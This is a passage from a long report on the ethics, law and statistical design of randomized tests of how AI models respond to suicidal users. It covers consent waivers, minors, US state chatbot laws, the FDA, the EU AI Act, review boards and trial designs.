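The condition about risk will cause the most argument. Minimal risk means that the harm or discomfort anticipated in the research is no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A suicidal user is in great danger with or without a study, but the rule concerns only the risk from the research. If the study compares two sensible wordings of the same referral, that risk is probably small.

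"Daily life" could mean the life of an average person or that of someone in crisis. The second reading would let researchers expose people to more danger because they are already in crisis, so a board should choose the first. The board should also remember that the skills training in the Simon trial had looked harmless beforehand. The more strongly a deployer argues that a new response could prevent suicides, the harder it is to maintain that a bad version would carry only minimal risk.

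The regulation does not define "practicably". Inconvenience to the company should not be enough to waive consent. A deployer with millions of possible volunteers has to explain why it can't ask them. A good explanation would be that the response will go to everyone and volunteers differ from other users in ways that could change the result. This is plausible when the test compares small differences in wording, because a modest bias could hide or reverse the effect.

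Boards may well disagree about when to waive consent. In 2013 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, wrote that boards "struggle to interpret whether and how the criteria should be applied". A waiver replaces the user's judgement with the board's, so how well it protects users depends on how well the board does its job. Waiving consent loses no participants and causes the least bias of any method that includes outside review.

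### The exception for emergencies

Another exception in the American rules allows research with more than minimal risk in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, when researchers have to treat people who can't speak. A crisis chat resembles these emergencies in some ways, since the user could die and the existing responses are largely untested.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets conditions that a chatbot test would have trouble meeting:

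- Patients must be unable to consent because of their medical condition, and there must be no time to reach someone who can consent for them.
- Researchers must have no reasonable way to identify beforehand the individuals likely to become eligible.
- Earlier studies must support the prospect of direct benefit to the participants.
- Researchers must try to reach a legal representative or family member in time for them to consent or object.

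A person who is typing can usually answer a question. But Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* also describes emergencies in which people are conscious but in shock, or have too little time to consider the risks. Some users in crisis might fit that description, but the detection software can't identify them. Contacting a relative could also be dangerous, since the user may have told the assistant about suicide because they couldn't tell their family.

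The exception's other safeguards would suit a crisis test. Researchers must consult the community participants will come from, publish their plans and the risks before they start, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. A deployer could do all of this without relying on the exception. It could ask people who have been suicidal to comment on both responses, and it could announce the test on a public page without revealing which users were in it. Consultation is not individual consent, though, and a deployer that consults only people who like its product will learn little about who might object.

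### Telling people afterwards

Telling users about a test afterward can let them ask questions, complain and withdraw their data, and it makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. It can't undo any harm the test has already caused. The emergency rules require researchers to inform participants as soon as feasible, while the five waiver conditions require it only "whenever appropriate".

The risks of telling users afterwards that they were in a trial are mostly reasons to deliver the notice carefully rather than withhold it. A message about a suicidal conversation could reach someone who is having a good week, or appear on a phone that a violent partner checks. Some users would be distressed to learn that the reply they got was chosen at random. The notice could sit inside the account under a neutral heading, and the user could choose whether to read more. It should explain in plain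 words how the arms differed and, once the results are in, which did better.

Telling users about the test before they answer the last follow-up question can bias their answers, because those who learn that they got the old response may rate it lower. Withdrawals can also bias the results if more people in one arm withdraw because a poor reply angered them. A deployer should honour withdrawals anyway and publish how many came from each arm, so that readers can judge how much they affect the results.

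### Users under 18

Adults can agree for themselves to take part in research. For children, American rules normally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement, which researchers call assent. The *Informed Consent Checklist* (1998) from OHRP, the federal office that oversees research on people, covers when a board may waive the parent's permission. The standard example is research on abused or neglected children, where requiring a parent's permission might not protect the child.

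A suicidal teenager may be in a similar position even if there is no abuse. Dobias and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that a caregiver will get involved without their agreement. Asking a parent for permission during a crisis would reveal the crisis, and some teenagers who learned this could happen would stop confiding in the assistant. Parents could give permission beforehand through linked accounts, with the teenager's assent. This would protect families with linked accounts, but the trial would miss teenagers whose parents are absent, hostile or unaware that their child uses the assistant.

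Deployers often don't know which users are children. Koko recorded no ages in its 2017 trial, but its users were about 18 on average, so the trial almost certainly included many minors. The registry entry that Syfrah reproduces lists the trial as open to children. In the Tumblr study, Dobias and colleagues asked for users' ages in the course on self-harm and analysed only those aged 13 to 19. Because of the route the study took through the review board, it needed neither parental permission nor a formal waiver of it, although the course was for teenagers who had hurt themselves.

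An adults-only trial will still include some children. If 1,500 of 10,000 flagged users are under 18, and age checks find 80% of them without excluding any adults, the remaining 300 minors will make up 3.4% of the trial's 8,800 participants. The deployer should therefore test only responses that would be defensible if a 15-year-old received them.

Excluding minors altogether also has a drawback, because they will keep getting a crisis response that nobody has tested on people their age. Once a trial in adults has found no sign of harm, a separate trial in teenagers would be easier to justify. That trial should have a board with expertise in adolescent suicide and should not treat a teenager's silence or acceptance of terms as assent.

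### Which consent for which test

For a test of two referral wordings, waiving consent is the best choice if both wordings give the same working number and clinicians accept both. Asking for consent during the crisis would make help harder to reach, and asking volunteers beforehand might produce results that apply only to volunteers. The deployer should announce publicly that it runs such tests, let users opt out in the settings, and tell participants afterwards. An opt-out will lose some people, but far fewer than a consent form would. If the researchers also want to ask users the next day about suicidal thoughts, they should request permission separately, after the referral and in the same way in both arms.

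A change in conversational policy, such as dropping a referral when the user refuses it instead of asking why, can affect a whole conversation or even several, and nobody can yet rule out that one version increases the danger. Testing it also requires follow-up with identifiable users. The deployer should therefore recruit adult volunteers beforehand and accept that the findings may not apply to people who would never volunteer. Waiving consent would give a more representative sample, but it is hard to call the risk minimal when the study is meant to find out whether one policy leaves people more suicidal than the other.

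A new handoff suits Zelen's approach because users can refuse it. The software would randomly choose which users to offer a conversation with a counsellor, and everyone else would get the current response. No information would leave the chat unless the user agreed. A board would still have to approve the use of data from those who got no offer. For a feature like Trusted Contact, which the user must set up in advance, the deployer could randomize the invitation to set it up and leave the crisis response alone. The user would then decide while calm, and the contact would also have to agree. An alert that goes to someone the user has not named, or against the user's wishes, should not be tested this way, because the user could not stop it by refusing.

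## Which laws and review bodies apply to a company that runs such a test?

The Common Rule sets the conditions for waiving consent, but it usually does not apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money. Other laws do apply, and some limit what either arm of a test may contain.

### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule covers research on people that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A university that takes federal money for such research has to promise the government to follow the rule, and many universities choose to hold all their research to similar standards. A company such as OpenAI or Google makes no such promise when it funds its own test.

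State law can apply where the federal rules don't. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. After Facebook published its news feed experiment, the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that the company had broken this law. No court appears to have applied it to an A/B test, but any widely used assistant has users in Maryland.

Working with a partner can also bring a company's test under the rule. If university researchers help to assign users, or receive records that identify them, their university will normally require its review board to approve the study. Koko's second trial avoided this requirement because the Stony Brook team only analysed records without names, and Cornell University used similar reasoning about its researchers' part in the Facebook experiment. If a federal grant funds the study, the rule covers all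 of it, including any part a company carries out.

Journals have no legal power over a company, but many refuse to publish research on people unless an ethics committee has approved it or decided that it needs no approval. This creates a bad incentive, because a company can avoid the requirement by keeping its results secret.

Even where the Common Rule applies, it covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It does not cover quality improvement, in which an organisation tries to do its own job better, but the two are hard to tell apart. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped intensive care units in Michigan adopt a short checklist for inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell sharply. In 2007 OHRP, the federal oversight office, decided that the project was research and had not gone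 through proper review, and data collection stopped. A few months later the office let the hospitals continue, because by then they were using the checklist only to care for patients.

A company that tests two helpline banners only to learn which one suits its own app has a fair case for calling the test quality improvement. But Freedman's standard of clinical equipoise requires a trial to be good enough to settle a disagreement among experts, and a test that does this produces generalizable knowledge. A deployer therefore can't easily use clinical equipoise to defend a test and also tell a review board that the test isn't research.

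### When a crisis feature becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate a company's trial even without federal funding. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, and the FDA judges that intention largely from what the maker claims. A panel that lists local helplines is probably not a device, but a chat exercise would be more likely to count as one if the company advertised that it reduces suicidal thoughts in people with depression.

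A company may face more regulation if it chooses a better outcome measure. One that counts completed helpline contacts can say it is testing a way to direct people to services, but one whose main outcome is a fall in suicidal thoughts will find it harder to deny a medical purpose.

If the feature is a medical device, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the trial and the FDA's consent rules apply. If the device poses a significant risk, the company also needs the FDA's permission before starting. A study of what an assistant does after a suicidal user refuses help might well count as significant risk, while a comparison of two helpline messages probably would not.

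The FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined the devices under discussion as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals. Read broadly, that definition could cover a barrier reduction intervention. But according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The meeting therefore did little to settle the regulatory position of ChatGPT or Claude.

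Members of the FDA's advisory committee saw promise in generative AI mental health devices, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), but warned against underestimating how susceptible people are to what an AI tells them, the effects of long-term use and the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) also lists privacy and the involvement of clinicians as concerns. The committee only gives advice, and the law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the FDA as just beginning to develop its rules.

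On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. The paper classifies a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A helpline panel acts with little independence, though an out-of-date number could have serious consequences. An assistant that decides whether to alert a relative would rank high on both scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA not to extend it to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. That limit would probably exclude most general assistants.

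### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

If a company's help page promises a helpline to anyone who mentions suicide, but one arm of a test doesn't show it, the promise is false for everyone in that arm. Unfairness is harder to prove because, although people can't avoid a test they don't know about, the company can argue that the findings will benefit other users.

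In 2014, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to act against Facebook over its experiment, partly because the company's data policy had not mentioned research when the experiment ran. The FTC took no public action. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

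States have similar powers. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### What California and New York allow in an arm

None of these laws governs what a company writes to a suicidal user, but laws in two states do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

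New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service "upon detection". The small differences in wording matter for a test. On a plain reading, the two laws affect possible arms like this:

| What one arm does | California | New York |
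|---|---|---|
| Gives no referral | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Words the referral differently or names another suitable service | Lawful | Lawful |
| Asks a few questions before the referral | Unclear, as the text sets no deadline | Riskier, as detection triggers the duty |
| Uses less sensitive detection software | Risky, as the duty depends on what the user expresses | Lawful only if the detection effort is still reasonable |
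| Stops repeating a referral the user has refused | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The laws in the last row still allow what would be the most useful test. Nepal and colleagues observe that current laws do not specify how a chatbot should respond to a refusal, so a company can compare different responses as long as both arms include the first referral.

Whether these laws cover a general assistant depends on their definitions. California's covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Many people use ChatGPT for company, so it would be hard to fit within that exclusion. New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship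 by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A general assistant has a better argument that New York's law doesn't cover it, but relying on that argument to withhold a helpline would be reckless.

The penalties also differ. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*. Users themselves cannot sue under the New York law, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

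From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will therefore cover 2026. The number of referrals measures protocol compliance. An operator whose assistant repeats a helpline ten times to someone who has refused it could report more referrals than one whose assistant asks why the person refused. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

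### The 2026 additions for minors

In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law requires a child-safety risk assessment before an operator makes a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot available (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An update counts if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A reworded banner probably doesn't count, but a new policy on refused referrals might. The law has no exception for releases to a small group, so a company may need the assessment before a test begins.

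If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, giving a number is not enough. The statute requires the operator to do at least one of two things: notify the parent on a linked account, unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A trial could in principle compare these two responses. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the operator must alert the parents, but the statute lets it choose the crisis line instead at this stage. But if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

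Adam's Law also limits which arms a company can test in ordinary conversation. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or from attempting to treat their mental health unless it is an FDA-regulated device made for that purpose. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone. The penalty for an intentional violation is up to $15,000 per affected child, so a company that deliberately withheld a referral from 1,000 children in one arm could owe up to $15 million.

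New York signed its own law on minors on 28 October 2026. It bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Before the signing, the law firm Fox Rothschild listed some of them, including outputs that imply a personal or professional relationship with the user and those framed as emotional appeals. Nepal and colleagues quote Claude Opus 5 telling a simulated user who had refused a referral, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A company would be unwise to test that reply on teenagers in New York without legal advice, even though many clinicians might consider it kind. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $25,000, and Levy reports that remedies can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, which could include a trial's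 results.

### The European Union

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act, which cover tests of high-risk AI systems under real-world conditions, appear to fit this situation. They require the company to get a national authority's approval for its test plan and informed consent from participants, who may withdraw at any time. The test can normally last no more than six months.

These articles probably don't apply to an ordinary A/B test of an assistant. They cover systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and only before those systems reach the market, and general conversation is not on the list. Emergency patient triage is, so a handoff tool that decided who needed urgent care might be covered. The Act's definition of "emotion recognition" requires biometric data such as a face or voice, so it excludes software that infers distress from text alone. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in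 force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported, but it did not make general assistants high-risk.

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A test arm that exploited the vulnerability of a disabled or very young user to keep them talking could violate the ban if significant harm was reasonably likely.

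The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for most tests. A message about suicidal thoughts can reveal someone's mental health, and the GDPR forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which a clause deep in the terms of service does not provide. Another allows scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. A third allows processing to protect people's vital interests, but only when they are physically or legally unable to consent. That might justify using a message to get help to an unconscious person, but not using it a month later to compare two arms of the test.

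A company therefore needs a lawful basis for processing the data even if an ethics committee agrees that users need not consent to the test itself. Removing names may not make the data anonymous, since the content of a conversation can identify the user. Even if the helpline reports only totals, the company has to process each user's message to decide who belongs in the test.

### What test records could do in court

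In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT was defective and had contributed to his death. They argue that the company had warning, and their complaint states that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that its safeguards worked, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither count from the logs shows whether a different response would have changed the outcome.

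A randomized test could provide evidence on that question for either side. If the test found a safer response but the company kept the old one, a bereaved family could use the results to show that the company knew of the danger and had a practical alternative. If the company promptly adopted the safer response, or found no difference in a large, well-run test, the test records would help it show that it had taken care.

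Even clear evidence of harm might not prove what caused one person's death. In the Simon trial, the hazard ratio of 1.29 for skills training implies that the offer caused about 22% of the self-harm in that arm (0.29 divided by 1.29), or 39% at the upper end of the confidence interval. Some American courts have looked for at least a doubling of risk before accepting statistics alone as proof that an exposure more likely than not caused an injury. A family would then need other evidence, such as the conversation itself.

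Not testing is bad for users and legally risky for the company, since a family can argue that failing to test a dangerous product was itself negligent. Lawyers may still advise against testing to avoid a record of damaging results, but Adam's Law will make records harder to avoid. It requires outside auditors to describe the testing a company did to check whether its safety measures for children work, and large operators need a first audit by 2029.

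Participants also need their records protected in lawsuits. Privately funded studies can apply to the US government for a certificate of confidentiality, which generally lets researchers refuse to give identifiable records to a court. The certificate protects participants without hiding the overall results, so it is a good reason for a company to seek formal review that the law does not require.

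### Who could review the test

The easiest outside option is a commercial IRB, a company that reviews studies for a fee under the same federal standards as a university board. It must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Commercial boards are often quick, but they depend on fees from those whose studies they review, and their quality varies. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office asked three boards to approve a trial of a fictitious surgical gel, and two refused but one approved it.

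An internal panel can review hundreds of tests, and its members know the product well enough to spot an unsafe default or a broken helpline link that an outsider would miss. Facebook set one up after the outcry over its news feed study, and managers sent sensitive proposals to a group drawn from different parts of the company. But employees on these panels work for the company whose plans they may have to reject, and the public usually doesn't see their decisions or their reasons.

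In 2013, before the scandal, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a more formal system of consumer subject review boards. These would be small company committees, with members of varied training, that judge experiments on consumers against principles agreed in advance. They would suit a deployer that runs too many tests to send each one to an IRB. For a crisis test, the board would need clinicians, people who have been suicidal, and at least some members whose income didn't depend on the company. Calo offered the idea as a thought experiment, and a company that adopted it would still have to decide whether the board could overrule its executives.

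Outside expert councils have more clinical knowledge but usually less power. OpenAI appointed an eight-member council on wellbeing in October 2025, but said the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The March 2026 workshop brought in many more people but was never meant to approve anything. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that participants needed permission to attribute remarks to one another, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies share. Such meetings can help show whether experts disagree, which a review board needs to know, but they can't replace the board's decision on a particular test.

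For a test on suicidal users, the best choice is an outside IRB with specialist members and an internal panel that checks how the product works. Where no law requires the review, the company should sign a contract that lets the IRB stop the test and publish its reasons. The contract should also cover large untested releases. Otherwise, if the IRB refused a test, the company could give the new response to everyone without testing it.

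## How should a randomized test be designed, and how many users would it need?

A review board can judge a test only if the plan specifies what each arm contains, what the software assigns at random and when, and how many people must take part.

### What the arms contain

Every arm should meet the same minimum standard of care. The assistant should at least recognise the danger, give a working helpline number, and urge the user to get emergency help when someone is about to act. The arms then differ only in what the assistant adds or how it words the response.

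The minimum help that participants receive should increase with their risk. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, Coppersmith, Dempsey and colleagues describe a possible trial for people who rate their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 10 on their phones six times a day. After a low rating, the software might choose at random between sending nothing and showing a pop-up list of crisis services. After a rating of 10, the researchers would consider a pop-up too weak and would offer a call from a clinician or an automated exchange that encourages people to seek help. They would sometimes send nothing at low risk partly because people who keep seeing the same pop-up may ignore it when they need it. For an AI assistant, that argument could justify testing how often to repeat a referral, but not whether to give one at all.

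Arms that are meant to differ in one way often differ in others too. Suppose arm B adds a two-minute exchange about why the user would not call the helpline. If more people in arm B contact it, the cause could be the answers they got, the questions themselves or the two extra minutes of conversation. A third arm with an equally long exchange on a neutral topic would help separate these causes, but the test would need 50% more participants. A deployer that only wants to know whether to adopt the exchange doesn't need the third arm.

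### Message, conversation, user or region

Randomizing each message separately produces the most data but makes for a poor test. If a user is asked about barriers to calling in one reply, gets only a helpline number in the next, and then calls, researchers can't tell which reply led to the call.

Randomly assigning each conversation to a variant works for tasks that end when the conversation does. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of AI agents for software work that used this method, so the same user could meet several variants. But a crisis may last much longer than a conversation. The doctor Hamilton Morrin and co-authors argue that some users drift towards a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, even when no single reply is plainly unsafe. An assistant with memory can also carry the effects of one variant into a conversation assigned to another.

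The user is therefore usually the right unit to randomize. The software assigns each person to one arm and keeps them there when they return. Some people will still see both responses because they have two accounts or use the assistant without logging in. If 10% of the people in each arm in effect get the other arm's response, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of the true one, and the test needs about 56% more participants.

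The analyst must then record one outcome per assigned user instead of scoring each message. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example about writing emails, in which the newer of two models does at least as well on both easy and hard requests. But its excellent first drafts encourage users to bring it harder requests, so over two rounds its success rate is 81.1%, compared with 86.65% for the older model. Similarly, if a kinder reply in a crisis test leads more people to reveal a suicide plan, the assistant in that arm will get harder messages and may fail more of them. Scoring by message could then make the kinder reply look worse.

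Li also shows that longer conversations can't replace more users. In a simplified model, extra turns make the estimate more precise only if the user and the assistant react weakly to each other. If they react strongly, small early differences grow, and each extra turn makes the estimate less precise.

Randomizing by region makes sense when one user's assignment affects another's outcome. If arm B sends many more people to a helpline, the queue also grows for callers from arm A. Comparing users can't detect that harm, but comparing regions with separate helplines can.

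Randomizing by region requires more users, because people in the same region resemble each other and each adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme*, the plan for a trial in rural Gujarat, uses a design effect of 1.59 for its school programme, which raises the sample from 2,866 pupils to 4,557. An assistant's regions would be much larger than schools, and with 10,000 flagged users in each, even a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of about 11.

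### At sign-up or at detection

Koko's A/B tool assigned each person to a study arm at sign-up. Jaroszewski and colleagues explain that it added up the values in the account's random ID, divided the sum by two, and used the remainder to choose the arm.

Koko never flagged 96% of the people who signed up, so comparing all of them would have obscured the effect. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Airbnb, gives a rule of thumb that if only 5% of users reach the feature under test, analysing those users alone cuts the variance of the estimate about 20-fold. At Koko's 4%, the reduction would be about 25-fold.

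Comparing flagged users alone is valid only if being flagged does not depend on the arm, an assumption that *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) sets out formally. Koko met this assumption because both groups used the same app until the software flagged someone. A warmer persona that starts at sign-up would probably violate it, since more people might confide in the assistant, including people in milder distress. The flagged users in that arm would then look healthier even if the persona helped nobody. The deployer would have to compare all users instead, or switch the persona on only after the software flags someone.

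Opt-in features are also difficult to test, because a deployer that randomly invites users to set up Trusted Contact learns which invited users accept but not which of the others would have. Deng and colleagues offer a statistical correction that assumes the invitation has no effect on people who decline it. That assumption may hold for a holiday-booking site, but an invitation to name a trusted person could hurt someone who has nobody to name.

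Assigning users when the software first flags them avoids most of this dilution and is the better choice for testing referral wording. However, some users will already know the old response from an earlier crisis, and the test can't evaluate the detection software or anything else that happens before the flag. After assignment, the analyst should count everything that happens to each user during follow-up, including on days when they don't mention suicide. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes the same practice in ordinary product tests.

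### False alarms and missed users

False alarms make a real effect harder to detect, so the test needs more users. Suppose a new response raises helpline contact from 10% to 14% among people in real danger, and nobody else contacts the helpline under either response. If every flagged user is in real danger, detecting that difference takes about 1,030 people per arm. If half of the flagged users are false alarms, the rates fall to 5% and 7%, and the test needs about 2,200 per arm. If seven in eight are false alarms, it needs about 9,300. The increase is larger when the outcome is a distress score, because people who are not in danger still add noise. With seven in eight false alarms, the test could then need 64 times as many participants as it would with none.

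A deployer can reduce the problem by using two cut-offs. Everyone above the lower one gets the standard crisis response, and only those above the higher one enter the test. The deployer could instead ask people whether they are in crisis and exclude those who say no. Koko's researchers decided beforehand not to do that, because some people might deny a real crisis.

Missing some users does not bias the comparison, but it limits whom the results apply to. In an example from *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022), one group is twice as large as another, but the software detects 50% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, so the ratio among participants is ten to one. If the smaller group were people who describe suicide in slang, the deployer would learn very little about them from the trial. Analysts can give the smaller group's results more weight, but not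 if the software has found only a handful of its members.

### When the model changes during the test

The simplest way to prevent a model update from affecting the results of a test is to keep all participants on the same version throughout. This suits a short study, but in one lasting several months, it could leave participants on an older model after the company has released a safer one.

The other option is to let the model change and randomize users within each version. If the arms always have equal shares of users, an update reaches both at once and the comparison stays fair. Changing the shares as well can bias the comparison, as when a company cautiously gives a new response to a few users and then to more.

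In this invented example, the two crisis responses are equally good, but a new model raises helpline contact in both arms. The deployer increases arm B's share of users from 10% to 50% on the day the model changes.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| New model | 700 of 5,000 (14%) | 700 of 5,000 (14%) |
| Total | 1,600 of 14,000 (11.4%) | 800 of 6,000 (13.3%) |

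Arm B appears nearly two points better only because more of its users had the new model. Comparing the arms within each model version and then averaging the differences gives the correct answer of zero. The response might also work better with one model than another, so the deployer should report the results for each version separately.

### Which design fits which question

The default design should have two parallel arms, with each user staying in the same arm throughout. It is easy to analyse and to explain to a review board, and can measure outcomes that take weeks to appear.

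A factorial design tests two or more changes at once. With 4,000 users, a deployer could combine two referral wordings with the presence or absence of a barrier reduction exchange, which makes four groups of 1,000. The deployer can then test each change by comparing 2,000 users with the other 2,000, as in a trial of that change alone. But finding out whether the exchange works better with one wording than the other takes about four times as many users as detecting a main effect of the same size. All four combinations must also meet the minimum standard.

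A stepped-wedge trial suits a change that everyone will get eventually, such as a gradual launch. All regions start with the old response and switch to the new one in random order, and analysts compare regions that have switched with those still waiting. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a plan for such a rollout in Noord-Brabant, a province with 365 suicides in 2017. The trial's main outcome is suicide deaths, which official statistics record, so the researchers expect to lose nobody to follow-up. The design's weakness is that more regions have the new response later in the trial, so the analysis must separate the response's effect from other changes over time.

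Micro-randomized trials randomize each person repeatedly, at every moment when the software might act. They suit brief prompts with quick effects. *Timely and Adaptive Strategies to Optimize Suicide Prevention Interventions*, a webinar summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a pilot with 87 adults who had recently left psychiatric hospitals. They answered questions six times a day for 28 days. Whenever someone reported a raised urge or intent to kill themselves, the software chose at random between suggesting ways of coping and sending nothing. The suggestions had small but significant positive effects on coping in the moment, and those based on the person's own safety plan worked better than general ones.

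That pilot shows that researchers can randomize short prompts for people at high risk who have agreed to take part and already have a safety plan. Its design is poorly suited to testing how an assistant handles a whole crisis, because one long conversation may still be affecting the person when the software randomizes them again.

A sequential design is better for testing what an assistant should do after a user refuses a referral. NIMH describes a study in which teenagers leaving a psychiatric hospital are randomized to daily supportive texts or standard care. Those who do not respond well enough are randomized again, to booster calls with a counsellor or written contact through a web portal. An assistant could likewise randomize users to one of two referral wordings, then randomize only those who refuse to one of two follow-up replies. The test would show which replies work best and whether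 the best follow-up depends on the first wording.

### Algorithms that move users to the winning arm

Fixed assignment keeps sending half of the users to an arm that may be doing worse. A bandit algorithm instead sends more new users to whichever arm looks better so far. This is appealing when users are suicidal, but whether it helps them depends on how the algorithm defines "better".

Clicks are the easiest outcome to use as a bandit algorithm's reward, because they arrive within seconds. In the earlier example of the two helpline buttons, the large one got more clicks but led to fewer conversations with a counsellor (3.6% against 4.8%). A bandit that rewarded clicks would therefore shift users to the large button, and faster than a product team could. If it sent 19,000 of 20,000 users there, the test would produce 732 conversations, compared with 840 under an even split.

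Shifting users toward the response that is ahead makes a test statistically weaker, even with a good outcome measure. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compared several allocation rules by simulation. Rules that kept some randomness had only slightly less power than fixed randomization and gave more patients the better treatment. In the worst case, power was about 3.5 times smaller, because the rule kept assigning patients to whichever treatment got ahead early. The estimates were also biased, most of all for the worse treatments.

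Defenders of adaptive allocation think its critics generalise from bad versions. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) argues that some procedures compensate for the extra variability and need not lose power. But *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), a systematic review, warns that analysts who ignore how the allocation depended on earlier results may get biased estimates or too many false positives. The evidence for methods that correct these problems comes mainly from theory and simulation.

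An adaptive test of crisis responses could be reasonable if the algorithm based assignments on completed helpline contacts and guaranteed every arm a share of users. Adapting doesn't help when outcomes take weeks to appear, because most users will have been assigned before the first results arrive. In most cases, a fixed split with a stopping rule protects users almost as well and gives a more trustworthy answer.

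### From simulation to crisis

A deployer can test a new response in stages, starting with simulated users and dropping any version that produces dangerous replies. It can then test the remaining versions on consenting volunteers who are not at acute risk, then on people in mild distress, and finally on people in crisis.

The best template for the volunteer stage is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a British trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they paid 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Across these groups, the researchers varied how much the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether they included personal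 details about the participant. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. All nine groups used the same fixed version of the model.

For ethical and safety reasons, the researchers studied one structured conversation in a general sample rather than use in a crisis. They also trained a second model to check each reply before the participant saw it and to have harmful ones rewritten. On later review, 0.09% of replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without this check, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

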